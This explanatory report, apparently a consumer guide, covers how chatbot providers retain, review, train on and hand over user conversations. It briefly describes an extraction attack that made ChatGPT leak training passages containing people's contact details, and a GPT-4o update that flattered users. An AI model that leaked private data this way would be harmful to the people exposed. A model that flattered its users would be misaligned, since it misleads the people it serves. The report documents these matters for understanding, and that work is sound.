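| Gemini, thumbs-down | May remain | May remain | May remain |
| Gemini, read by a reviewer | May remain | May remain | May remain |
| Claude, deleted only | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Claude, thumbs-down | May remain | May remain | May remain |
| Claude, flagged and read by a reviewer | May remain | May remain | May remain |

In the plain case, OpenAI and Anthropic have until 9 April to finish deleting the chat, so it should be gone a day before the first date in the table. OpenAI allows up to 30 more days to clear backups of deleted Library files in business workspaces. If backups of consumer chats followed the same timetable, a copy could last until 9 May. Google would need until about 10 May to clear its main systems and until about 10 September to clear its backups.

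The thumbs-down makes little difference on 10 April but a large one a year later. Google could keep the conversation until about March 2030, and Anthropic, under its 2025 rules, could keep it until about March 2032. The woman can't shorten either period by deleting the chat on 10 March, because the copy attached to her feedback is kept on a separate schedule.

ChatGPT's retention period is harder to work out because OpenAI's retention page has no separate rule for feedback or reviewed chats. The ordinary 30 days may apply, since neither is among the exceptions the page lists. But if OpenAI had taken a copy for review or training, that copy might already have lost its link to her account by 10 March. It would then fall under the exception for de-identified chats, and OpenAI could keep it indefinitely. A cautious user would plan for that possibility.

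If a reviewer at Google reads the chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, as it can with feedback. Anthropic has no separate period for reviewed chats, so the table assumes that its systems flag the chat as a possible violation and a person then checks it. Anthropic could then keep the text until about March 2029. A question about tiredness shouldn't be flagged, but a classifier could flag it by mistake.

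None of these dates covers a PDF that ChatGPT saved to her Library, which would stay there until she deleted it separately.

If she had used a temporary chat on 1 March, she would have had nothing to delete on 10 March. OpenAI's copy, and Anthropic's under its default, should be gone by 31 March. Google's would last until about 1 May. Under the rule Google dropped in November 2026, its copy would have been due for deletion on 4 March.

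If she had left the saved chat alone, Gemini would delete it automatically around 1 September 2028, or around 1 June 2027 if she had chosen the three-month setting. ChatGPT would keep it until she deleted it.

### Does safety justify keeping every chat?

Providers have a good reason to keep some chats after a user has finished with them. Suppose a man turns off chat history and uses a chatbot on 1 March to write letters to elderly people about a fake inheritance. Each letter looks like ordinary business correspondence, so the automated checks don't flag it. A victim's daughter reports the fraud on 5 April. The provider would have deleted the letters a month earlier under a 72-hour limit, but under a two-month limit its investigators could find them, look for other accounts that had produced similar ones, and train their classifiers to recognise the pattern.

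Deleting ordinary chats quickly and keeping only those that the checks have flagged would work if the provider always recognised abuse at the time. But some chats, as in this example, look harmless until somebody complains, and to cover those cases the provider has to keep chats it has no reason to suspect.

How much this matters depends on how often abuse is discovered after the third day but before the end of the second month, and Google hasn't published a figure. OpenAI and Anthropic run large chatbots with a 30-day period for temporary chats, though they can keep particular logs longer for safety or legal reasons. Google should therefore be able to say what the second month adds, even though the other companies' practice doesn't prove that 30 days is enough, since they may also miss cases.

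The privacy risk of a longer period is easier to estimate. If a person's use stays steady, the number of chats the provider holds grows in proportion to the retention period. Someone who has ten chats a day with history off would have about 30 on Google's systems under the old rule and about 600 under the new one. A thief who broke in or an employee who misused their access could read two months of that person's chats instead of three days' worth. A court could also demand the logs for a case unrelated to safety.

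A blanket retention rule may do the most harm to the people who most wanted to avoid having their chats kept. Users who turn history off have had to find the setting, and some will have done so because they were about to ask about an illness, a divorce or a crime. The rule keeps their chats so that the provider can investigate a small number of people who turned history off for worse reasons.

A provider can reduce the risk without going back to three days. It could store these chats apart from its other systems and give access only to the staff who investigate abuse. It could also keep its classifiers' results longer than the chats themselves, as Anthropic's 2025 rules allowed for flagged chats. Those results wouldn't help with the inheritance letters, because nobody had flagged them, but they could help the provider recognise a repeat offender.

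In Europe the length of the period is also a legal question, because the GDPR lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. Google relies on legitimate interest for its safety work, so a regulator could ask it to show why 72 hours was no longer enough. A reasonable first question would be how many investigations failed in the past year because Google had already deleted the chats.

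## Checking whether conversations are used for training, personalisation or advertising

A provider can use a stored chat to train later models, personalise the user's other chats or choose advertisements. These uses have separate rules and often separate settings, so refusing one may not stop the others. Training is the hardest to reverse, so it is the one to check before typing anything.

### How a chat becomes training data

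One of the most detailed public accounts of training on users' prompts is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. It describes how they built InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, largely from prompts that customers had typed into a test page for the company's API.

They began by selecting prompts. They dropped near-duplicates and took no more than 200 from any one customer, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. They then filtered the training prompts for personal details. For about 13,000 prompts, contractors wrote or supplied a good answer. For about 33,000, contractors ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst. (The contractors also wrote some of the prompts.)

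The written answers served as examples to imitate. At each token, training software checks how much probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.20, the error, or loss, is −ln(0.20), about 1.61. The software then works out how each weight contributed to the loss and moves it slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

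After one such step the probability might be 0.21 and the loss 1.56. Training repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

The rankings served as preference signals. The researchers trained a second model to give each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicted which answer a person would prefer:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance. The researchers then adjusted the chatbot's weights so that it produced higher-scoring answers. A chat can therefore influence a model even if nobody trains the model to copy the text.

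Providers now describe similar steps in much less detail. Google has reviewers suggest better answers in some Gemini chats and trains on their suggestions. OpenAI may send portions of chats to outside companies for annotation. Anthropic says in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data".

Outsiders can't check how well these filters work. Jennifer King, who led the study of six American developers, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove. A filter would probably catch the date of birth in the blood test PDF, since it has a standard format, but might miss a sentence such as "I'm the only vet in the village and everyone has noticed I'm exhausted."

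### Why a later refusal doesn't undo it

Suppose OpenAI copies the woman's ferritin chat into a training set on 15 March and she opts out on 20 March. Her opt-out covers new conversations. If she also deletes the chat, OpenAI may be able to remove it from the training set, unless it has already separated the copy from her account. Once a model has finished training, engineers can't find and erase her chat within it, because the chat slightly changed billions of weights that millions of other texts also changed.

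The provider could retrain the model without a user's chat, but doing so for one person would cost far too much. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on a particular text. It is difficult to prove that such an adjustment has removed all of the text's influence.

A model trained on a text may be unable to repeat it. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word. They estimated that GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The rate rose with the size of the model, the length of the opening and the number of times a passage appeared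 in the data.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and after a while it sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing real people's contact details.

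Chatbots also copy existing text in response to ordinary requests. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues found that for some chatbots up to 15% of the output matched text on the web, counting matches of at least 50 characters. A 50-character match can be a stock phrase, so the figure overstates how much private material might emerge.

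All three studies tested models that are now old, and they looked for public or published training text, not chats. Outsiders don't have the providers' chat logs to compare with a model's output, so the rate at which models recite conversations is unknown. The effect of repetition suggests that a model is unlikely to recite a question somebody asked once, but more likely to recite a signature block that a person pastes into hundreds of chats.

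### Current defaults and where to change them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all trained models on adults' consumer chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude unless the user opted out. The table shows where to opt out and what opting out doesn't cover.

| Chatbot and date of rules | Default for adults | Where to refuse | What refusing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (autumn 2026) | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Chats already used, and conversations the user rates (2025 rule) |
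| Gemini (October and November 2026) | On until the November change, now being rolled out | Settings, History, "Chat content including text & uploads" (previously "Keep activity") | Feedback, anonymised data and safety uses |
| Claude (autumn 2025) | On, with a choice at sign-up | Privacy Settings | Feedback and chats flagged for safety review |

In 2025, OpenAI's rules let it train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer, even if the user had opted out of training. People who have opted out can avoid this by not rating answers in sensitive chats.

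Paying for Gemini doesn't by itself exempt a user's chats from training. A post on the forum Hacker News on 4 November 2026 drew attention to training on subscribers' chats, and *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) confirms that Google's help pages did not distinguish between free and paid plans. Gemini now has a separate training setting. Users who already had history on should check it, because the box may already be ticked.

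The box for chat content doesn't cover recordings. McNeal describes a second box for audio and for the video and screen-sharing in Gemini Live, the app's voice mode. This second setting is off by default, but under Google's October rules the written transcript of a voice chat counts as ordinary chat content. A woman who read her lab results aloud could therefore have kept the recording out of training while the results in the transcript were still used.

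Google can also train on chats that began with another company. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, records that Google changed Gemini's privacy notice to cover conversations users import from other AI services, along with data from connected apps. Someone who had opted out at OpenAI would need to opt out again at Google before importing her old chats into Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI*, Google is introducing separate settings for training on Search data, so opting out in Gemini doesn't cover a medical question typed into Google Search.

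Grok and DeepSeek also trained on consumer chats by default in February 2026, and Meta AI and Copilot did so in May 2025. Business accounts are normally exempt, though an organisation can choose to share its data with OpenAI for training.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to be an exception among the large providers. It trained on Claude users' chats only if they had opted in, according to Wheeler's (2025) *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to companies' terms. An earlier notice, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, had set Anthropic's default retention period at 30 days.

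On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats unless users refused. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, its programming tool, when used from those accounts. Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API were exempt, including when customers used the API through Amazon's or Google's cloud service.

New Anthropic users chose whether to allow their chats to be used for training when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters, with a big black "Accept" button at the bottom. aggregoctt's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, a reposted news article, describes smaller print underneath that asked to use the person's "chats and coding sessions", next to a switch already set to "On". Pressing "Accept" without changing the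 switch allowed training. A "Not now" button postponed the decision.

The pop-up said the terms would take effect on 28 September, and the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave the same date as the deadline for choosing. Anthropic's announcement is still dated August but now gives the deadline as 8 October, so the company evidently extended it and edited the page. After the deadline, people had to allow or refuse training before they could continue using Claude, but they could continue either way.

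Anthropic extended retention to five years for people who allowed training and kept the 30-day period for those who refused, though for saved chats the 30 days in practice run from deletion. If someone left the training switch on, a chat they began on 1 November 2025 could remain with Anthropic until November 2030. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats for future training, but *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), notes that users can't withdraw data Anthropic has already used.

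The new rules did not apply to old chats unless the user resumed them, so a user could easily bring an old chat under the rules by accident. Suppose the woman had discussed an earlier blood test with Claude in May 2025, left the switch on in September and returned to the same chat in November to ask one more question. The chat would then count as resumed, and the new rules would cover it. She could have avoided this by starting a new chat and retyping only the figures she needed.

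Anthropic said it made the change mainly because chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would improve later models' coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention would support this work.

Critics objected mainly to the way Anthropic asked. The reposted article warned that many users might press "Accept" without reading, and the market research company EMARKETER wrote that people might feel misled when they learned about the five years. Neither measured how many users misunderstood the screen. In Anthropic's favour, the switch was on the first page and one tap turned it off. But the screen combined two decisions, accepting new terms and donating chats, and the quickest way to get back to work was to agree to both, as Anthropic wanted.

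In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from a cookie banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. This shows that many people's answers depend on the layout, and so are weak evidence of what they want. The figure doesn't transfer directly to Anthropic's screen, which did offer a refusal on the first page.

In a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. The ruling doesn't settle Anthropic's legal position, because the company relied on legitimate interest rather than consent. According to Wheeler, the stated interest is ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society", which is so broad that it is hard to see what use of a chat it would exclude.

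The default outlasted the criticism. In September 2026 ABC News still listed Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini among the chatbots that learn from conversations.

### What a memory feature stores

A memory feature stores text about the user outside the model and adds some of it to later prompts, without changing the model's weights. If the provider removes the text, the model no longer receives it, so a user can undo personalisation in a way she can't undo training.

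Gemini's Memory draws on past chats to produce what Google calls "personalised insights", which may include sensitive information. Eligible users can read and edit a summary of these insights, or see it by asking Gemini "What do you know about me?" Instructions that users write for Gemini are separate and remain until they delete them. According to Search Engine Journal (2025), Gemini began drawing on past chats in August 2025, with the setting on by default. Google now cites consent as its legal basis for Memory for users in the EU and the UK.

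Deleting a Gemini chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise later chats. Deleting an email that Gemini has read in a connected app may take days to have an effect. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from. For example, a user who wants to remove the fact that she has low iron has to delete the chat and then check her saved memories under Settings > Personalization.

Memory can also copy a fact into new conversations. If ChatGPT answers a question about dinner with "since your iron is low, try lentils", the dinner chat now contains the medical fact. Deleting the original chat and the memory would leave that copy in place. If training is on, OpenAI may train on the dinner chat, which looks harmless in the history.

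Training and memory are controlled separately, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other. In ChatGPT and Gemini, a temporary chat isn't used for training or added to memory, so it suits a single sensitive question better than changing several settings and changing them back.

### Who uses chats to choose advertisements

A provider can truthfully promise never to show chats to advertisers and still use those chats to decide which advertisements a person sees. The advertiser specifies the audience it wants to reach or the subject it wants to appear beside, and the provider does the matching. OpenAI says on its help page that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI itself uses them to choose advertisements.

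| Provider | Do chats help to choose ads? | Date of rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on plans with ads | February 2026 |
| Meta | Yes, in most countries | December 2025 |
| Google (Gemini) | No | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | No, Claude has no ads | February 2026 |

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. It said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and that users could limit personalisation in their settings. It also said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics. Under that rule, no ad for iron tablets should have appeared beside the ferritin question. The rule covered only where ads appear, so a user who wants to keep a health chat from influencing ads elsewhere can turn personalisation off.

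Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see outside the chatbot, on services such as Facebook and Instagram. A person who asks about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would exclude health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects. The only way to opt out entirely was not to talk to Meta AI. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

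Google states that it isn't using Gemini chats to show ads and promises to say so clearly if this changes. The promise covers the Gemini apps, which don't include Search, according to Google's list. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Either company could change its policy, but Anthropic has less reason to, because it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, while Google's main business is advertising.

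### Should training be on by default?

The case for training on real conversations is that they show better than any other source what people need from a chatbot and where it fails them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, argues that shared content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. A chat can include a patient's misreading of ferritin on her lab report, the chatbot's confusing reply and her correction, while a textbook would only explain ferritin. Chats also show how scammers phrase requests to avoid a safety check. Defenders can add that people who opt in are unlikely to be typical users. If most were programmers, later models might improve mainly for programmers.

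Training on data from real use doesn't always improve a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is a reason to use ratings carefully, but providers still need to understand the user preferences they reflect.

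Providers may not need to train on everyone's chats by default. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on tens of thousands of prompts. If 1% of 100 million users opted in, a provider would still have chats from a million people. Modern training uses more data, and rare failures may not appear in a small sample. Yet Anthropic built models that competed with OpenAI's and Google's while it still asked consumers to opt in. Anthropic could reasonably claim that training on chats by default would improve Claude, but its record makes it hard to argue that a good chatbot requires it.

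The main objection to having these settings on by default is the lack of consent. Users who never noticed a setting are treated as having agreed to it, and the people they write about have no say. If a user mentions her sister's miscarriage, for example, the sister can't opt out. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and OpenAI gives similar advice. But both companies also invite users to connect their email and upload their files, which makes this advice difficult to follow. King recommends removing all personal information from medical files before uploading them.

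Providers can exclude sensitive chats from training. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate area for medical questions, in January 2026, it said it would not train its main models on conversations there. This protects only people who use that area. If someone asks the same question in an ordinary chat, the default training settings apply, even though the information is just as private.

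Minors have a stronger claim to protection, because a thirteen-year-old who describes a crush or an eating disorder can't have it removed from a trained model at eighteen. Anthropic requires Claude's consumer users to be adults. Google turns on the Gemini activity setting by default only for people aged 18 or over. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that let a parent turn off training for a teenager's linked account. This works only if the parent knows about the setting and the teenager agrees to link the account, and teenagers with something to hide from a parent are the least likely to agree.

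## Who at the provider can read a conversation

If users refuse to let their chats be used for training, the provider's staff and contractors have one less reason to read them, but several others remain. The table shows the usual arrangements, though the details differ between companies.

| Why a person reads the chat | Who reads it | What may identify the user | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
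| Rating answers to improve the model | Staff and contractors | The text and uploads, sometimes account details | Refusing training, at Google and OpenAI |
| User feedback | Trained review teams | The text and uploads, sometimes from earlier chats too | Not sending feedback |
| Safety flag | Safety staff and contractors | The text, and usually the account | No setting |
| Support request | Support staff | The account and the chat in question | Usually, not asking for help |
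| Security investigation | Authorised staff and contractors | The text, account and device details | No setting |
| Internal research | Researchers, who may see only summaries | Depends on the method | Depends on the provider |

### Google's reviewers

Google has people check the answers in what it calls "a subset" of Gemini chats, but it doesn't say what proportion. Some reviewers work for Google and others for outside companies.

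Reviewers may see things the user never typed. When Gemini operates apps on someone's Android phone, it takes screenshots that can include anything visible on the screen, and reviewers look at these if "Keep activity" is on. Gemini also sometimes starts listening by mistake when a noise sounds like "Hey Google". Google uses transcripts of those recordings, with help from reviewers, to reduce these mistakes, so a contractor could read a remark that nobody meant to send.

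Google's promise to disconnect chats from the user's account covers only those it sends to contractors, not those its own employees read.

Disconnecting chats from accounts also has a drawback for users. Google says a reviewed chat remains after the user deletes her activity because the copy is no longer linked to any account.

Under the October 2026 rules, turning off "Keep activity" or using a temporary chat stops human reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but not from reading them for safety. Google published those rules before it separated the history and training settings in November, so it is safer for a user with the new settings to refuse training and also use a temporary chat for anything she wouldn't want a quality reviewer to see.

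### How a safety flag leads to a reader

Software normally examines a chat before any safety reviewer does. On a support page about its most capable models, Anthropic describes automated review as the default for the data it retains. In a typical system, a classifier scores each chat, and those above some threshold are queued for a person, who reads them and decides whether they broke the rules. The reviewer often needs the surrounding messages, because a question about a toxin may come from someone planning a poisoning or from a pharmacology student. The reviewer also needs a way to get from the chat to the account, in case the provider has to suspend it.

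Most chats in such a queue may be harmless even if the classifier is good. Suppose a provider handles ten million chats a day, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its classifier catches 90% of the abusive chats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The queue then holds 900 abusive chats and 9,999 harmless ones, so about eleven in every twelve chats a person opens are harmless. These numbers are invented, but harmless chats also outnumber abusive ones in real queues whenever abuse is rare. Nurses, crime novelists and biologists are probably more likely than most people to have their chats flagged.

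A reviewer may also have to act without being sure what a user intends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group who had got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they were trying to make a weapon. In the most serious cases, a provider may also report a user to the police.

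*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced systems for monitoring misuse without retaining some business customers' prompts and replies. Anthropic's system will do this only "eventually". If it works, it will weaken the argument that safety checks require a stored copy of every consumer's chat.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tell users

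On its consumer data page, as it stood in autumn 2026, OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised staff and contractors may read a chat:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to provide support or troubleshoot the product;
- to handle legal matters;
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out.

The opt-out therefore affects only the last reason. The second reason also covers cases where the user hasn't asked for help, because OpenAI can troubleshoot a problem "affecting the product experience". OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it, trains them in privacy and logs every access. Unlike Google, it doesn't promise on this page to disconnect a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it.

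Anthropic's consumer help pages in 2025 said that employees couldn't read conversations by default. The exceptions were chats users had sent as feedback and chats designated staff needed to read to enforce the company's usage rules. In February 2026, Christakis compared five chatbots and counted Anthropic's Claude among those whose providers reserved the right to have people read chats. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data it retains from its most powerful class of models.

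In its 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft warned that both people and software might process what users typed, and told users not to share anything they didn't want reviewed. King and colleagues found that Microsoft removed names and phone numbers before training, but users can't tell from this whether someone investigating a safety flag would see those details.

### Meta's contractors

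In August 2025 Business Insider published interviews with four contract workers who reviewed users' conversations with Meta's chatbot (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). They had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, two companies that recruit people to help train AI. The workers said that users treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and gave it their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some sent explicit photos. They also said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients.

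Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that two of the four contractors had seen selfies and all four had repeatedly seen chats containing details such as the user's name, gender and hobbies.

Four people's accounts don show how often this happened across Meta, and they may have worked on unusual projects. But Meta's reply supports part of their account. A spokesperson said that the company limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it, but that those on personalisation projects may access "certain personal information" under its published policies. So Meta intended contractors on some projects to have such details. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) labels the episode a harmful incident and a possible breach of data protection law, but this is a classification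 of press coverage, not a regulator's finding.

Meta's users had less control than Google's or OpenAI's. Meta's AI terms in 2025 allowed manual review of conversations, and in a November PolitiFact article, Briceño (2025) found that Meta's AI tool gave people no way to refuse.

Other companies have had similar trouble with voice assistants. In 2019 the *Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive Siri recordings, and Bloomberg found that Amazon had thousands of people around the world reviewing Alexa clips. People tell chatbots much more than those users told voice assistants, which they mostly gave short commands.

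### Why removing the account link isn't enough

Disconnecting a chat from an account removes one identifier but leaves everything the user wrote, which can still identify them. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

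The blood test PDF would be easier to trace, even after a filter had deleted the name. It has a date of birth and the clinic's address, and the laboratory's normal range for ferritin usually reveals the patient's sex. Suppose the clinic serves a town of 20,000 people. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. If residents were spread evenly among them, the chance that nobody else in town shared hers would be:

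(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71

These three facts would therefore single out about 71% of residents. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of people across the United States had a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth. Philippe Golle later estimated closer to 63%. To attach a name, someone would still need a second source, such as a voter list or a birthday post on Facebook.

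European regulators' 2026 draft guidelines set three conditions for calling data anonymous, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The data must contain no combination of details unique to one person, it must be impossible to match to information held elsewhere, and it must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The woman's lab report would probably fail all three even without her account attached.

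Removing the link between a conversation and the user's account gives the user some protection. A contractor who rates hundreds of chats has little time to look people up, and can't gossip about users they don't recognise. But it protects the user far less if the reader is someone who knows them, such as a neighbour, or if someone steals the whole collection.

### Summaries that nobody reads chat by chat

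A provider can also study how people use a chatbot without anyone reading their conversations. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio to do this in 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as "What task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every chat in a sample. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

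Claude might describe the ferritin chat as "asking whether low iron explains tiredness". Software would group that description with many similar ones, and the researchers would see only a label for the group, such as "interpreting blood test results", and a count.

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic ran studies designed by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts. The outside researchers had no access to the raw chats, and Anthropic's staff checked every cluster before handing it over. In each study, staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters, partly to avoid publishing ways around the company's safeguards.

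Anthropic then gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster.

This is good evidence that the published summaries were safe, but the test covered nothing else. Anthropic gave the specialists a list of risks to test and explicitly left out its general handling of user data, its internal use of the system and the security of its computers.

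The summaries can also be wrong. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every chat, it will find one, however small. Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its prompt encourages Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. A researcher who believed such a description could conclude that thousands of ordinary users were doing something harmful.

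Refusing to let Anthropic train on a chat may not keep it out of these studies. Anthropic mentions requiring permission for model improvement only for the Claude Code sample, so the two samples of ordinary Claude chats may have included people who had refused. Anthropic also does not always keep the summaries separate from individual accounts. It promises that nobody sees the underlying chats when it uses Clio for research, but in 2024 it used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, and then removed the accounts.

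### The Copenhagen enzyme dispute

In September 2026 a group of biologists had to decide whether to believe Anthropic about who had used their chats. On 23 September the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viral DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed an enzyme beside a series of repeats resembling those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knew what the new system did.

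Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), he had come across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had studied them for four years and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team hadn't published its findings, but its members regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared details of the unpublished work with it. Mestre later told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that extensions had also given Claude access to parts of his research files on Google Drive and his Slack messages.

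He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic denied this, telling *The New York Times* that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team couldn't access them. The newspaper's report of 27 September also appeared in *The Irish Times* as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

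In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that Mestre considered the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. He told Anadolu that he couldn't say whether Claude had drawn on his work. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that he has nevertheless stopped using Claude.

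The overlap between the two findings is weaker evidence than it looks. Mestre points out that they involve the same genes in the same viruses, but two teams searching the same viral DNA for odd reverse transcriptases would find the same genes independently. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems". Independent rediscovery, with people choosing a promising place to look, would explain everything reported so far.

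Anthropic's denial is hard to reconcile with its consumer terms, which since autumn 2025 have let it train on chats unless the user opts out. They could both be true if the model that ran the search finished training before Anthropic used any chats, or if the company doesn't count a filtered and rewritten conversation as a "transcript". The denial, as the press quoted it, doesn't name a model version or define "transcript". Read as broadly as possible, it would mean that Anthropic still hadn't trained Claude on the chats it had asked to use more than a year after announcing the change, which would surprise many users who left the training setting on.

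The claim about the biology team is just as hard to check from outside. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had built "a single team" to do everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. This doesn't contradict the denial, since people can train a model without access to customers' chats, but it makes the internal barrier more important.

### What an outsider could verify

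Mestre's team can check for themselves whether they used consumer or business accounts, how the training switch was set, and when they shared the unpublished work. Those facts would largely settle whether Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on the chats, but they wouldn't show whether it did.

They could also question the version of the model that ran the search, without giving it web access. If it connected "jumbotrons" with these enzymes, that would be strong evidence that the team's material had reached its training data. A failure to do so would prove little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Later versions would be unsuitable for this test because they may have learned the nickname from news coverage.

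In 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why a company's staff consulted their personal data, though they generally can't learn the employees' names. A chatbot user in the EU could therefore ask a provider such as Anthropic for the dates and purposes of any access to their chats, but the answer would come from the company's own logs.

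An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could search the training data for distinctive phrases from the Copenhagen manuscripts, compare the access logs with a list of the biology team's accounts, and read the agents' records to see why one stopped at this enzyme. Mestre wants providers to ask for explicit consent, keep the data a model sees while answering separate from its training data, and let users audit which connected services an AI agent can reach. Users could check the consent request and the connected services themselves, but they would need an auditor to confirm that the provider kept the two kinds of data separate.

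## How courts and police obtain conversations

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a provider says it stores, but a court can make the provider keep records, hand them over and answer questions under oath. The largest example so far is the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles without permission to build AI products.

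A dozen similar cases joined the copyright case against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most of the disputes over evidence. The publishers want ChatGPT users' conversations because these could show how often the chatbot repeats their articles. The users are not parties to the case, and most will never know whether their chats are part of it.

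### The order to keep deleted chats

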